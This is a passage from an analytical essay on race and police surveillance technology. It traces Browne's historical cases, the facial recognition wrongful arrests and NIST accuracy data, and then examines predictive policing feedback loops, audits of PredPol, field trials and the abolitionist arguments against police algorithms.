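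Her second case is the Book of Negroes, a ledger that British officials compiled as they left New York at the end of the American Revolution. The British had promised freedom to enslaved people who left rebel owners and joined their side, and the owners wanted them back. Greene explains in *Digital Dark Matters* that between April and November 1783 the officials recorded some 3,000 names, along with each person's appearance, personality, destination and any former owner. Although the ledger described people much as a slaveholder would have, they lobbied to be listed because they needed an entry to leave New York and get away from slaveholders.

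New York's lantern laws date from 1713, the year after an uprising by enslaved people in the city. They required enslaved Black and Indigenous people over 14 to carry a lit lantern if they went out after dark without a white person. Ordinary residents could seize anyone who had no light, and the punishment was a whipping.

Browne calls such practices racializing surveillance, meaning surveillance that enforces racial boundaries and produces discriminatory, often violent, treatment. Besides keeping watch on an existing group, the lantern law led everyone in the street to treat a Black person without a light as out of place. Lentin (2017), in *Black sousveillance against prototypical whiteness thinking with Simone Browne*, therefore reads Browne's book as an account of how technologies help to make race.

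Browne also adapts the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's term "epidermalization", which describes how a society imposes an identity on people because of their skin. In "digital epidermalization", a machine such as a passport reader produces a supposed truth about a person's race or identity, and officials believe it over what the person says. Browne's term "dark sousveillance" covers the ways Black people have watched their watchers and kept out of their sight. Enslaved people sang warnings about slave patrols, forged passes and wore disguises. In 1848 Ellen Craft escaped from Georgia dressed as a white man, with her husband posing as her slave.

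### What connects the lantern to the camera?

The claim that facial recognition descends from these practices might mean that they led to it. To show this, a historian would need to find methods, laws or records that later institutions took over. The software has a different origin. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system for his PhD about 50 years ago. It compared the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. Later engineers trained neural networks on photographs from the web. The police could still be a causal link, since historians have traced some southern forces back to slave patrols. But Browne's cases do not establish that link. New York ended slavery in 1827 and founded its police department in 1845, so a historian would have to show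 what carried over.

A weaker claim, which the lantern law and the ledger support well, is that old and new practices serve the same purpose by different means. The lantern made particular people visible to strangers who had power over them, as cameras do when a city puts most of them in Black neighbourhoods. The ledger linked a description of the body to permission to travel, and so does a biometric passport. The comparison is imperfect because passport checks apply to every traveller, while the lantern law applied only to enslaved people.

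Branding is closer to an analogy for facial recognition. A brand injured people and marked them as property, whereas facial recognition uses a feature they already have and does not mark them as property. The comparison is a reminder that identifying people by their bodies can support someone else's claim over them, but it explains little about how a police facial recognition search works.

Browne's evidence therefore mostly supports the claim that facial recognition functions similarly to the lantern law. The comparison is useful because it suggests asking whom a new system makes visible, who is looking, and whether the person being looked at can dispute the result. It cannot show that facial recognition has the same effects as the lantern law, because that requires evidence of how police have used facial recognition.

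### How a wrong match becomes an arrest

In a database search, a program converts the face in a photograph into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every stored face and returns the most similar faces. A wrong result will therefore usually resemble the suspect, which makes it more dangerous than a name picked at random.

In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A camera recorded the thief, but the picture was poor and a shadow covered part of his face. Police had the image run through facial recognition software, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. They had no eyewitness, so they showed a photo lineup to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who had seen only the video. The employee picked Williams, and police did not check his alibi. In January 2020 they arrested him in front of his family and held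 him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture of the thief, he held it beside his own face to show that they had the wrong man.

The employee's choice depended on the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had already selected someone who resembled the thief, and the employee then chose him for that resemblance. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, report that tainted line-ups of this kind have led to at least seven wrongful arrests. They work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams. Detroit's police chief at the time also blamed "sloppy" investigation.

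Browne's idea of digital epidermalization fits the case well, since the police trusted a match over the face of the man in front of them. But the same thing has happened to white people. A bank investigator looking into fraud in Maryland emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought they looked similar, and Williams spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler, whose organisation also represents her, say the detectives never checked whether she could have been in Maryland and did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant.

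Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States in April 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 by 10 June. The fifteenth was probably a North Carolina man whose three months in jail had come to light the week before. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gave the fifteenth as Robert Dillon, the man in the Florida lawsuit, but he was already on the April list. In November a court allowed a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky. He was not on the April list, and the ACLU's June list of states did not include Kentucky, so the total is now at least 16.

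The ACLU says most of those arrested were Black but gives no number. Press reports on the individual cases identify at least eight of the first 14 as Black, including all three people arrested in Detroit. At least three of the 14 are white. These numbers are too small and incomplete to calculate an error rate from. Nobody knows how many searches the police ran on each group, and a person who pleads guilty may never learn that a face search led to the arrest.

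### Accuracy by race

Tests give better evidence about the software. The US standards agency, NIST, has programs compare good portraits of two different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each program to make about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures how the rate varies between groups (*FRTE Demographics*). The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best systems as of March 2025, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe.

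The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation's researchers that the difference between racial groups in practice was only about 1.5 times. He has an interest in a low figure, but there are also reasons not to apply NIST's ratio directly to American police work. The ratio uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for race, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting and labelling. An average also obscures differences between products. In 2019, NIST found that some programs did not have high false positive rates across groups in database searches, and that the most equitable were among the most accurate. The federation found that some companies had since reduced the gap while others had let it grow. None of these tests uses the dark, blurred footage that police often rely on, where errors are much more common.

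The British police system that the National Physical Laboratory tested also made far more false matches for Black people than for white people. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says police run about 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs, and that officials have bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had earlier lobbied successfully to use the system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

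Even a program that is equally accurate for everyone could put Black people at greater risk, because the result also depends on whose photographs are in the database. Suppose police hold photographs of 100,000 people from group A and 50,000 from group B, although the groups are the same size. The program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of faces within each group, and never matches a face from one group to a face from the other. A search for a suspect from A will then produce an average of one false match, and a search for a suspect from B an average of 0.5. If the error rate were also 23 times higher for A, the averages would be 23 and 0.5. Real systems do not all search in this way, but NIST confirms that the make-up of the database can magnify a program's errors. Past arrests therefore affect who becomes a suspect today. This link to earlier surveillance is causal and does not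 depend on a comparison with slavery.

### Rules on police use

Police departments often tell officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead. New York's policy includes this rule and requires a specialist unit to review each image. Officers there still arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a face search and a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

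Detroit adopted stricter rules when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Royal Examiner reports that officers there can no longer go straight from a face search to a witness identification. They also cannot seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. At the start of 2025, 15 states had laws on police face recognition. Maryland restricts searches to certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defence about them, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police use altogether.

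The courts have begun to set limits too. On 6 November 2026, in Osorio's case, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The ruling may have less effect than it appears to, because in most known cases police had other evidence besides the match, such as a line-up that the match had tainted. Detroit's rules address that problem more directly.

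A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of facial recognition matches in arrest warrants. But sponsors of the state's proposals first want to learn how police use the technology, Janoski (2026) reports in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*. Members of Congress have revived a bill that would stop federal agencies using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation, according to Kimery (2026) in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

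### Should software recognise Black faces better?

The argument for equal accuracy is that if a program makes more false matches for Black people, innocent Black people run a greater risk of arrest, and a more accurate program would reduce that risk. Companies improved their gender classifiers after Gender Shades, and some have narrowed the gap in false matches since NIST began to publish it.

Nabil Hassein, a software developer, rejected this aim in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Given how police and prisons treat Black people, Hassein saw no reason to help the state recognise them. The writer Zoé Samudzi agreed in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep It That Way* (2019), arguing that it is not progress to make Black people equally visible to software that the authorities will use against them. In *AI and Blackness* (2021), Dancy and Saucier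 argue more generally that AI ethics must go beyond bias and representation, because a system can include Black people and still rest on an idea of the human that excludes them.

Samudzi's title suggests that bad software protects Black people, but the evidence for that is poor. Software would protect them if it failed to find them, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that the rate of missed matches varies relatively little between groups. The large differences are in false matches, which lead the police to the wrong Black people.

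Hassein's main point applies even to accurate software, though, and is harder to answer. Better accuracy can make a system more attractive to buy and easier to defend. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a year and 1% of them point to an innocent person, putting 100 innocent people under suspicion. If a better program cuts the rate to 0.1% and the force responds by running 200,000 searches, the number rises to 200. The force will also have identified far more people correctly. Whether that is good depends on why it was looking for them, since a correct match can identify a kidnapper or someone who attended a lawful protest.

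Huynh-Watkins and Newell (2024), in *Abstracting Injustice*, explain how surveillance can wrong people even when it makes no mistakes. They draw on neorepublicanism, the political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes, but who is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. In the same way, police who can identify anyone have power over people they have never bothered. But since the objection is to power that people cannot control, warrants, audits and a right to inspect the system could meet at least part of it without a ban.

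The Book of Negroes also gives a reason not to oppose inclusion in every case. People lobbied for a place in it because recognition by the authorities got them out of New York. A Black traveller at a passport gate or a Black person unlocking a phone has a similar interest in software that recognises them. Hassein's argument is strongest where the person gains nothing from the search and cannot refuse it, as in most police investigations.

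### Capers's case for watching everyone

The legal scholar Bennett Capers, a Black former federal prosecutor, draws a different conclusion from critical race theory. In *Race, Policing, and Technology* (2017) and a later article that imagines policing in 2044, he argues that more surveillance could make policing less racist, provided that it covers everyone. Officers who know nothing about a stranger fall back on race as a sign of danger, and Capers wants to give them better information. An officer could use face recognition to learn that a young Black man is not wanted for anything, and a scanner that detects guns at a distance to see that he is unarmed, and so would have no reason to stop him.

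The number of pointless searches makes this proposal worth taking seriously. In 2013 a federal judge found that New York police had made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and that about 83% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. Officers frisked the person in 52% of stops and found a weapon in only 1.5% of those frisks, which left more than two million frisks that found no weapon. A reliable scanner might have made most of them unnecessary. Capers accepts that his plan would reduce people's privacy, but points out that Black people already lose theirs when police stop and search them. Watching everyone would make white people share that loss.

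It would also solve part of the database problem. If police searched photographs of the whole population instead of people they had arrested, past policing would no longer make group A more exposed. Only the differences in the program's accuracy would remain.

Surveillance has not been applied evenly. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, mainly in disproportionately non-white areas. Staff acting on false matches followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. In 2022, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that US police departments with face recognition had larger racial disparities in arrests. Their comparison cannot show that the software caused the difference, since the departments that adopted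 it may have differed already, but it does not support the hope that the technology by itself makes policing fairer. Johnson told Capital B that face recognition was something "we jumped on too quickly".

Capers could answer that these are examples of the selective surveillance he wants to end. A harder objection is that the officer's screen would draw on the same arrest records as Chicago's risk score, so after a scan, a man with several arrests and no convictions might attract more attention than he does as a stranger. If cameras also recorded every minor offence in a city, police could not pursue them all and would have to choose, which would bring back the discretion Capers hopes to remove.

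Derrick Bell's thesis of interest convergence raises a political difficulty. If white residents came under the same surveillance, they might demand strict limits on it for everyone, which would also help Black residents. But they might equally secure exemptions for their own neighbourhoods, and the United States would then use its better equipment to watch mainly Black people, as it did before.

A city could test part of the proposal by giving gun scanners to randomly chosen police districts and publishing stops, searches and false alarms by race. If officers in those districts frisked fewer unarmed Black people, and false alarms did not replace the old frisks, Capers would have good evidence for his central claim. Hassein could still object to a version that added face recognition, because even if it reduced frisks, it might give police a record of where everyone had been.

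## Does predictive policing reproduce racial harm?

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, so that officers can act before it happens. Critics expect forecasts based on records of unequal policing to send officers back to the same Black neighbourhoods. Researchers have tested this with simulations, audits of real forecasts and field studies. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

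### Places and people

PredPol was reportedly the most widely used program for forecasting places. The Markup (2021) reports that professors at UCLA derived it from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The program divides a city into squares measuring 500 feet on each side and calculates for each one

expected crimes per day = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θ* × *ω* × *e*^(−*ωt*)

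Here *μ* is the square's usual crime rate, *t* is the number of days since a past crime, *θ* is how many further crimes each crime tends to set off, and *ω* is how quickly that effect fades. If *θ* is 0.5 and *ω* is 0.1, a burglary at first adds 0.05 expected burglaries a day, and about half of that increase is gone after a week.

At the start of a shift, officers receive a map with the highest-scoring squares marked as boxes. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that PredPol advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in each box. In the city Jabri studied, officers went to the boxes between calls and patrolled as usual. The forecast doesn't identify suspects, so officers decide whom to stop.

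Other programs score people. Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) opens with the case of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited him to warn him against committing crimes. McDaniel had no violent record, but he was one of about 400 people on an early version of the Strategic Subject List. He told The Verge in 2021 that neighbours took the police attention to mean he was an informer, and that attackers later shot him on two occasions because of it. In 2017, the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a later version of the list and found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men.

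In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people selected by their programs. At least one in ten of those people were minors, according to a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation cited by The Markup. In a 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights.

Los Angeles used predictive policing to target both places and people. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), PredPol was used to forecast property crime, and a separate programme, LASER, to find areas at risk of gun violence. LASER also ranked individuals. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found that people gained a point each time the police had contact with them, so a stop could raise a person's score, which could then be used to justify stopping them again.

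### How the feedback loop works

LASER's points create a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. Forecasts of where crime will occur can have the same problem. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B because they used to patrol A more. Each day's patrol discovers 10 offences.

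If every patrol goes to the district with more records, district A gains 10 records a day and district B gains none. After 30 days the records show 360 offences in A and 40 in B. The police now seem to have strong evidence that A has nine times as much crime as B.

Dividing patrols in proportion to the records looks fairer, but it preserves the error. On the first day, officers spend 60% of their time in A and find six offences there and four in B. The new records have the same ratio as the old ones, so patrols are divided the same way the next day. After 30 days, the records show 240 offences in A and 160 in B. The error has not grown as a proportion, but the department now has four times as many records that seem to confirm it.

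If the department has one patrol and sends it to a single district each day by a lottery weighted by the records, these figures are only averages, and early luck affects the outcome. B has about a one in four chance of ending up with more records than A in the long run, although the two districts never differed.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol allocation as draws from an urn, in which each ball is a recorded crime and its colour is the district. The ball drawn decides where the patrol goes, and any crime the patrol discovers adds another ball of that colour. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run division of patrols depends only on the starting records and chance. If one district has even slightly more crime, such as a rate of 11% against 10%, it is certain to receive every patrol eventually.

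The proof does not show how long this process takes. With those two rates and 50 initial records in each district, police would have to discover roughly 7,000 offences before the second district received 60% of patrols. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more and the program discards old records, as PredPol did. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, which used estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, nearly all patrols went to one district within 1,000 days.

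Most police records also include crimes that residents report, wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. When reported crimes and crimes that police discover have equal weight, their formula splits patrols between Oakland's two busiest districts by giving the busiest about 60%, slightly more than the 57% that drug use there would justify. Their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm were less reassuring, because the division of patrols varied widely from one run to the next.

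As a correction, they also proposed discarding a larger share of the offences discovered in places that police visit often. In the example, officers spend 60% of their time in A, so the department would ignore 60% of the offences they discover there and 40% of those they discover in B. That leaves 2.4 new records in each district on the first day, correctly showing that crime is equal.

| Rule | Records in A after 30 days | Records in B after 30 days | A's share |
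|---|---|---|---|
| Send every patrol to the district with more records | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| Divide patrols in proportion to records | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Divide in proportion and apply the correction | 134 | 114 | 54% |

The correction works slowly because the old records remain, but A's share keeps moving towards half. A department could apply it without access to the program's internal workings, since it only filters the input data. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents everywhere report the same share of it. If officers search young men in A for drugs and ignore the same conduct in B, the corrected records will still show more crime in A.

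The example leaves out deterrence. If patrols in A prevent burglaries that residents would have reported, A's record grows more slowly, and the program may send officers elsewhere. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences such as drug possession, which enter the records mainly when police look for them.

### Simulations with city data

Lum and Isaac studied drug crime because health surveys offer an estimate of drug use that does not depend on the police. They built a synthetic population of Oakland that matched the census and used a national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police made about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. Both areas are largely non-white and low-income.

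They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the estimated rates of drug use were similar. To simulate feedback, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent officers. Its forecasts for those places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

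PredPol never directed drug patrols in Oakland, so this is evidence of what the algorithm would do with such records. The company also said its software should not be used to predict drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, replies that the argument is not specific to drug crime, because any program using unadjusted police records would have the same problem. Some customers ignored the company's advice. The Markup found almost 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey.

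A second objection is that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live is a poor map of drug crime. HRDAG responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. This only partly defends the comparison, because police are more likely to see drug use on the street. The feedback result, however, would hold even if the map of users were wrong.

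Later simulations show that the feedback loop does not always send more police to Black neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which uses simple statistics to find areas with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops. When trained on all the city's crime records from 2018 and 2019, both increasingly sent officers to white neighbourhoods.

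PredPol was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot mapping over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. This comparison matters because a department that drops its software will still use records to plan patrols. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh similarly noted that police relied on data long before these programs existed.

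Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports, which many people consider safer than arrest data. It predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes to the police. Biased records can therefore leave a neighbourhood with too little protection as well as too much policing.

### Audits of real forecasts

In 2020 and 2021 reporters found millions of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties, and compared the places they targeted with census data. In 25 of the 38, Black residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the whole jurisdiction. The same was true of white residents in only eight.

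The pattern was common but not uniform. In the typical jurisdiction, the correlation between an area's forecasts and its share of Black residents was weak, at 0.16. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, in some cases because the software targeted shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas. The census areas were much larger than PredPol's boxes, which may have hidden some of the disparity. In a small sample of mostly white areas, the boxes usually fell on the blocks where more Black or Latino people lived.

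PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no information about race and sent more patrols to places where residents reported more crime. The audit had no independent measure of crime, so it cannot rule out his explanation. It shows who would have received the extra patrols, but not whether crime in their neighbourhoods warranted them.

A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had already found a similar disparity in Indianapolis, where the software would have given Black residents 150% to 250% of the patrols that white residents received. The researchers could reduce the gap by changing the algorithm, though this made its predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, and MacDonald said it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

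His answer depends on whether a patrol is a benefit or a burden, and it can be both. Studies of hot-spot policing have found that it reduces crime. But The Markup also cites New York research that found a surge of police in targeted areas lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. A Black shopkeeper who wants fewer robberies and a Black teenager whom officers keep stopping may reasonably judge the same patrol differently.

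The audit found little sign that the forecasts changed what police did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, the arrest rate in a targeted area was about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Los Angeles officers spent less than a minute in most of the forecast locations. A biased forecast cannot start a feedback loop if officers ignore it, although they may still use it to justify patrolling where they already planned to go.

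*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under 0.5%, matched a crime of the right type, place and shift. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. Plainfield officials said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, which made the city a convenient place to test accuracy because patrols sent in response to the forecasts could not have prevented the predicted crimes.

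These figures make the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types that the program predicted, so even if each had matched a different forecast, only 1.4% of forecasts would have been correct. The share of crimes that the program anticipated is more informative. It anticipated 34 of the 336, or about 10%, which is still poor for a city that received around 80 forecasts a day. Plainfield is also a small city, and the company had warned another customer that the software might not work well where there was little crime.

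### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map of a division. The researchers randomly picked one of the two maps, and officers patrolled from it without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

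At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. The data were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler nonetheless say in the introduction to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the algorithm doubled the amount of crime prevented. Brantingham and Mohler disclose that they are co-founders and directors of PredPol.

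They mainly tested whether the algorithm changed the racial and ethnic makeup of the people arrested, and found no significant difference. Black people accounted for 41.0% of arrests on analyst days and 40.6% on algorithm days, and Latino people for 45.2% and 46.0%. The total number of arrests did not rise significantly in any division either.

Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 with the analysts' maps to 326 with the algorithm's. Arrests of Black people there rose from 82 to 182. The researchers attribute the overall increase to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, and found no increase in arrests per crime. Black people made up 49% of arrests in the boxes on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days. After accounting for division, this difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 6% of all arrests on algorithm days were in the boxes, so even a large effect there would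 barely change a whole division's figures.

The trial cannot establish whether arrests were fair, because it only compared two ways of choosing patrol areas. If Black people would make up 30% of arrests under fair policing but made up 41% under both the analysts' maps and the algorithm's, the trial would show no difference despite the injustice. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. Their results show only that the racial mix of arrests was not noticeably worse with the software than with the analysts it might replace.

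The trial's design was also unsuited to detecting feedback loops. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so what officers recorded on one day could influence both maps afterwards. A loop might have distorted both maps without creating a difference between them. The trial also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and arrests were only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

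### What happens inside a box

Jabri addressed a different question by comparing boxes police were told about with similar boxes they were not told about. On 20 November 2019, a US police force serving more than a million residents added two types of burglary to its PredPol forecasts. Officers began to receive a new set of boxes, but the company kept generating the old set in the background, which gave Jabri a record of where officers would otherwise have gone.

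The boxes that officers received had about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a reduction of nearly a third. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding area. This is better evidence of a benefit than the Los Angeles trial provides, although Jabri had no data on where patrols went.

The benefit came with a wider racial disparity. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in and around the boxes, but arrests of Black people did not. Weaker evidence suggested that Black people also faced more arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. The result for violent crime was clear only when Jabri included the area around the boxes, and it comes from a single jurisdiction. It is still the most direct evidence that acting on a forecast can affect Black and white people differently.

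This is compatible with the Los Angeles result. Sending police to a box may widen the racial gap in arrests whether an algorithm or an analyst picks the box. In that case, switching from analysts to software, or back, would change little.

Jabri's results also suggest that patrols can either lower or raise later forecasts for the same box. Patrols reduced burglary and robbery, but they may have increased recorded traffic offences. Feedback should therefore be less of a problem for a department that leaves traffic and drug offences out of its data.

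### Did Chicago's list protect anyone?

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a US policy institute, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list, a 2013 pilot that covered 426 people. They reported in 2016 that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that police had used the list, which was meant to prevent shootings, to look for suspects after shootings had happened.

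The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. It tested both the list and how Chicago used it, and officers had received little guidance on what to do with it. The study did not compare results by race. But if most of the people on the list were Black, as most of the top scorers were later, Black residents bore most of the extra police attention without any measurable gain in safety. Chicago changed the model several times afterwards, so the result may not apply to later versions.

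### What police use now

Several US cities have stopped using predictive policing software. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* records that Los Angeles ended its use of PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting program, in 2018. Forecasting is now one feature of larger products that also track patrols and manage police data, which makes it harder for outsiders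 to tell which departments use it. The United States has no public register of local police forecasting systems.

Person-based prediction has also continued in new forms. Techdirt reported that 404 Media had found in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers. The units pass the information to local police, who stop people they do not suspect of any specific crime. Assessing the racial effect would require records of whom the police stopped and what they found.

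*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes other departments using AI to draft reports, analyse evidence and sort through camera footage. These tools do not forecast crime, but the reports they help write may become data for programs that do.

Crime forecasting remains common in Britain. Of the 33 police forces that Amnesty International identified in 2025, 32 had used systems that forecast crime by place. Amnesty argues that these systems direct police to poor areas and areas with many Black residents, where officers already stop people disproportionately. Its report is good evidence of how widespread the systems are and how residents experience them, but it does not separate the software's effects from those of ordinary policing. Avon and Somerset's app, which scores individuals, was still in use when Wilding and Burgess investigated it in 2026.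 The government plans an AI-based crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, or systems that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime.

Some cities respond to similar data with more than police patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, risk terrain modelling compared crime records with land use and showed that many serious assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. The method still depends on police records and can inherit their gaps. But a mistaken forecast might lead to an unnecessary park, which would harm residents less than being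 searched by police without good reason.

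## Why do abolitionists want police algorithms ended rather than corrected?

Much of the criticism of predictive policing concerns forecasts that are wrong or unfair, and the obvious remedy is a better forecast. Prison abolitionists reject that remedy because they object to what police do with a forecast even when it is right. Their argument has four premises:

1. Policing and imprisonment do serious harm even when they work as intended.
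2. An accurate tool makes police and prisons more effective.
3. Correcting a tool's bias makes police and prisons look more legitimate, which helps them keep their money and powers.
4. People should not strengthen a harmful institution when they could help to shrink or replace it.

If all four claims are true, people should try to end police algorithms rather than correct them. The claims about effectiveness and legitimacy are empirical, the claim about what people should do is moral, and the claim about harm is partly empirical and partly moral.

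### Harm, accuracy and legitimacy

The law professor Peter Salib, who proposes a very different remedy, collects evidence of the harm in *Abolition by Algorithm* (2025). He reports that people held in jail before trial often lose their jobs, even if prosecutors later drop the charges. Couples are more likely to divorce after one of them goes to prison, and former prisoners tend to have worse health. These findings cannot settle whether the harm outweighs the crimes that police and prisons prevent, or whether some offenders deserve it.

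Abolitionists need only show that a tool usually does more harm than good in police hands. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* sets out a stronger version of the argument, in which police necessarily use every tool for oppression. One counterexample would refute that version, such as officers tracing a phone to find a missing child.

The premise about effectiveness is true of some tools and not others. A face search that returns the right person helps police make an arrest. But Pennsylvania spent nearly ten years developing a sentencing score that had no effect on sentences, as the philosopher Dasha Pruss recounts in Inquest's *Carceral AI is here. It’s time to fight back*. A city could also use an accurate forecast to decide where it doesn't need officers.

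The premise about legitimacy is the hardest to test. Akbar argues in *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* that legal scholars keep recommending investments in the police that "relegitimize" them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, based in the Skid Row area of Los Angeles, formed in 2011 over a similar concern. Reformers wanted better rules for national security surveillance, including criteria that would not overtly discriminate against Muslims. The coalition thought such rules would help police watch anyone whose behaviour they considered suspicious. A fairer rule could plausibly put more people under surveillance, but individual cases cannot show how often this happens. Researchers could compare how budgets and powers changed in police departments that corrected a biased system and in those that dropped one.

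### What abolitionists want to end

Few abolitionists object to computing itself. In *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*, Ruha Benjamin describes abolition as building new things as well as ending harmful ones. She contrasts Appolition, an app that turned users' spare change into bail money, with Promise, a company that offered software for monitoring people on release. Both could get someone out of jail, but Promise would keep them under supervision.

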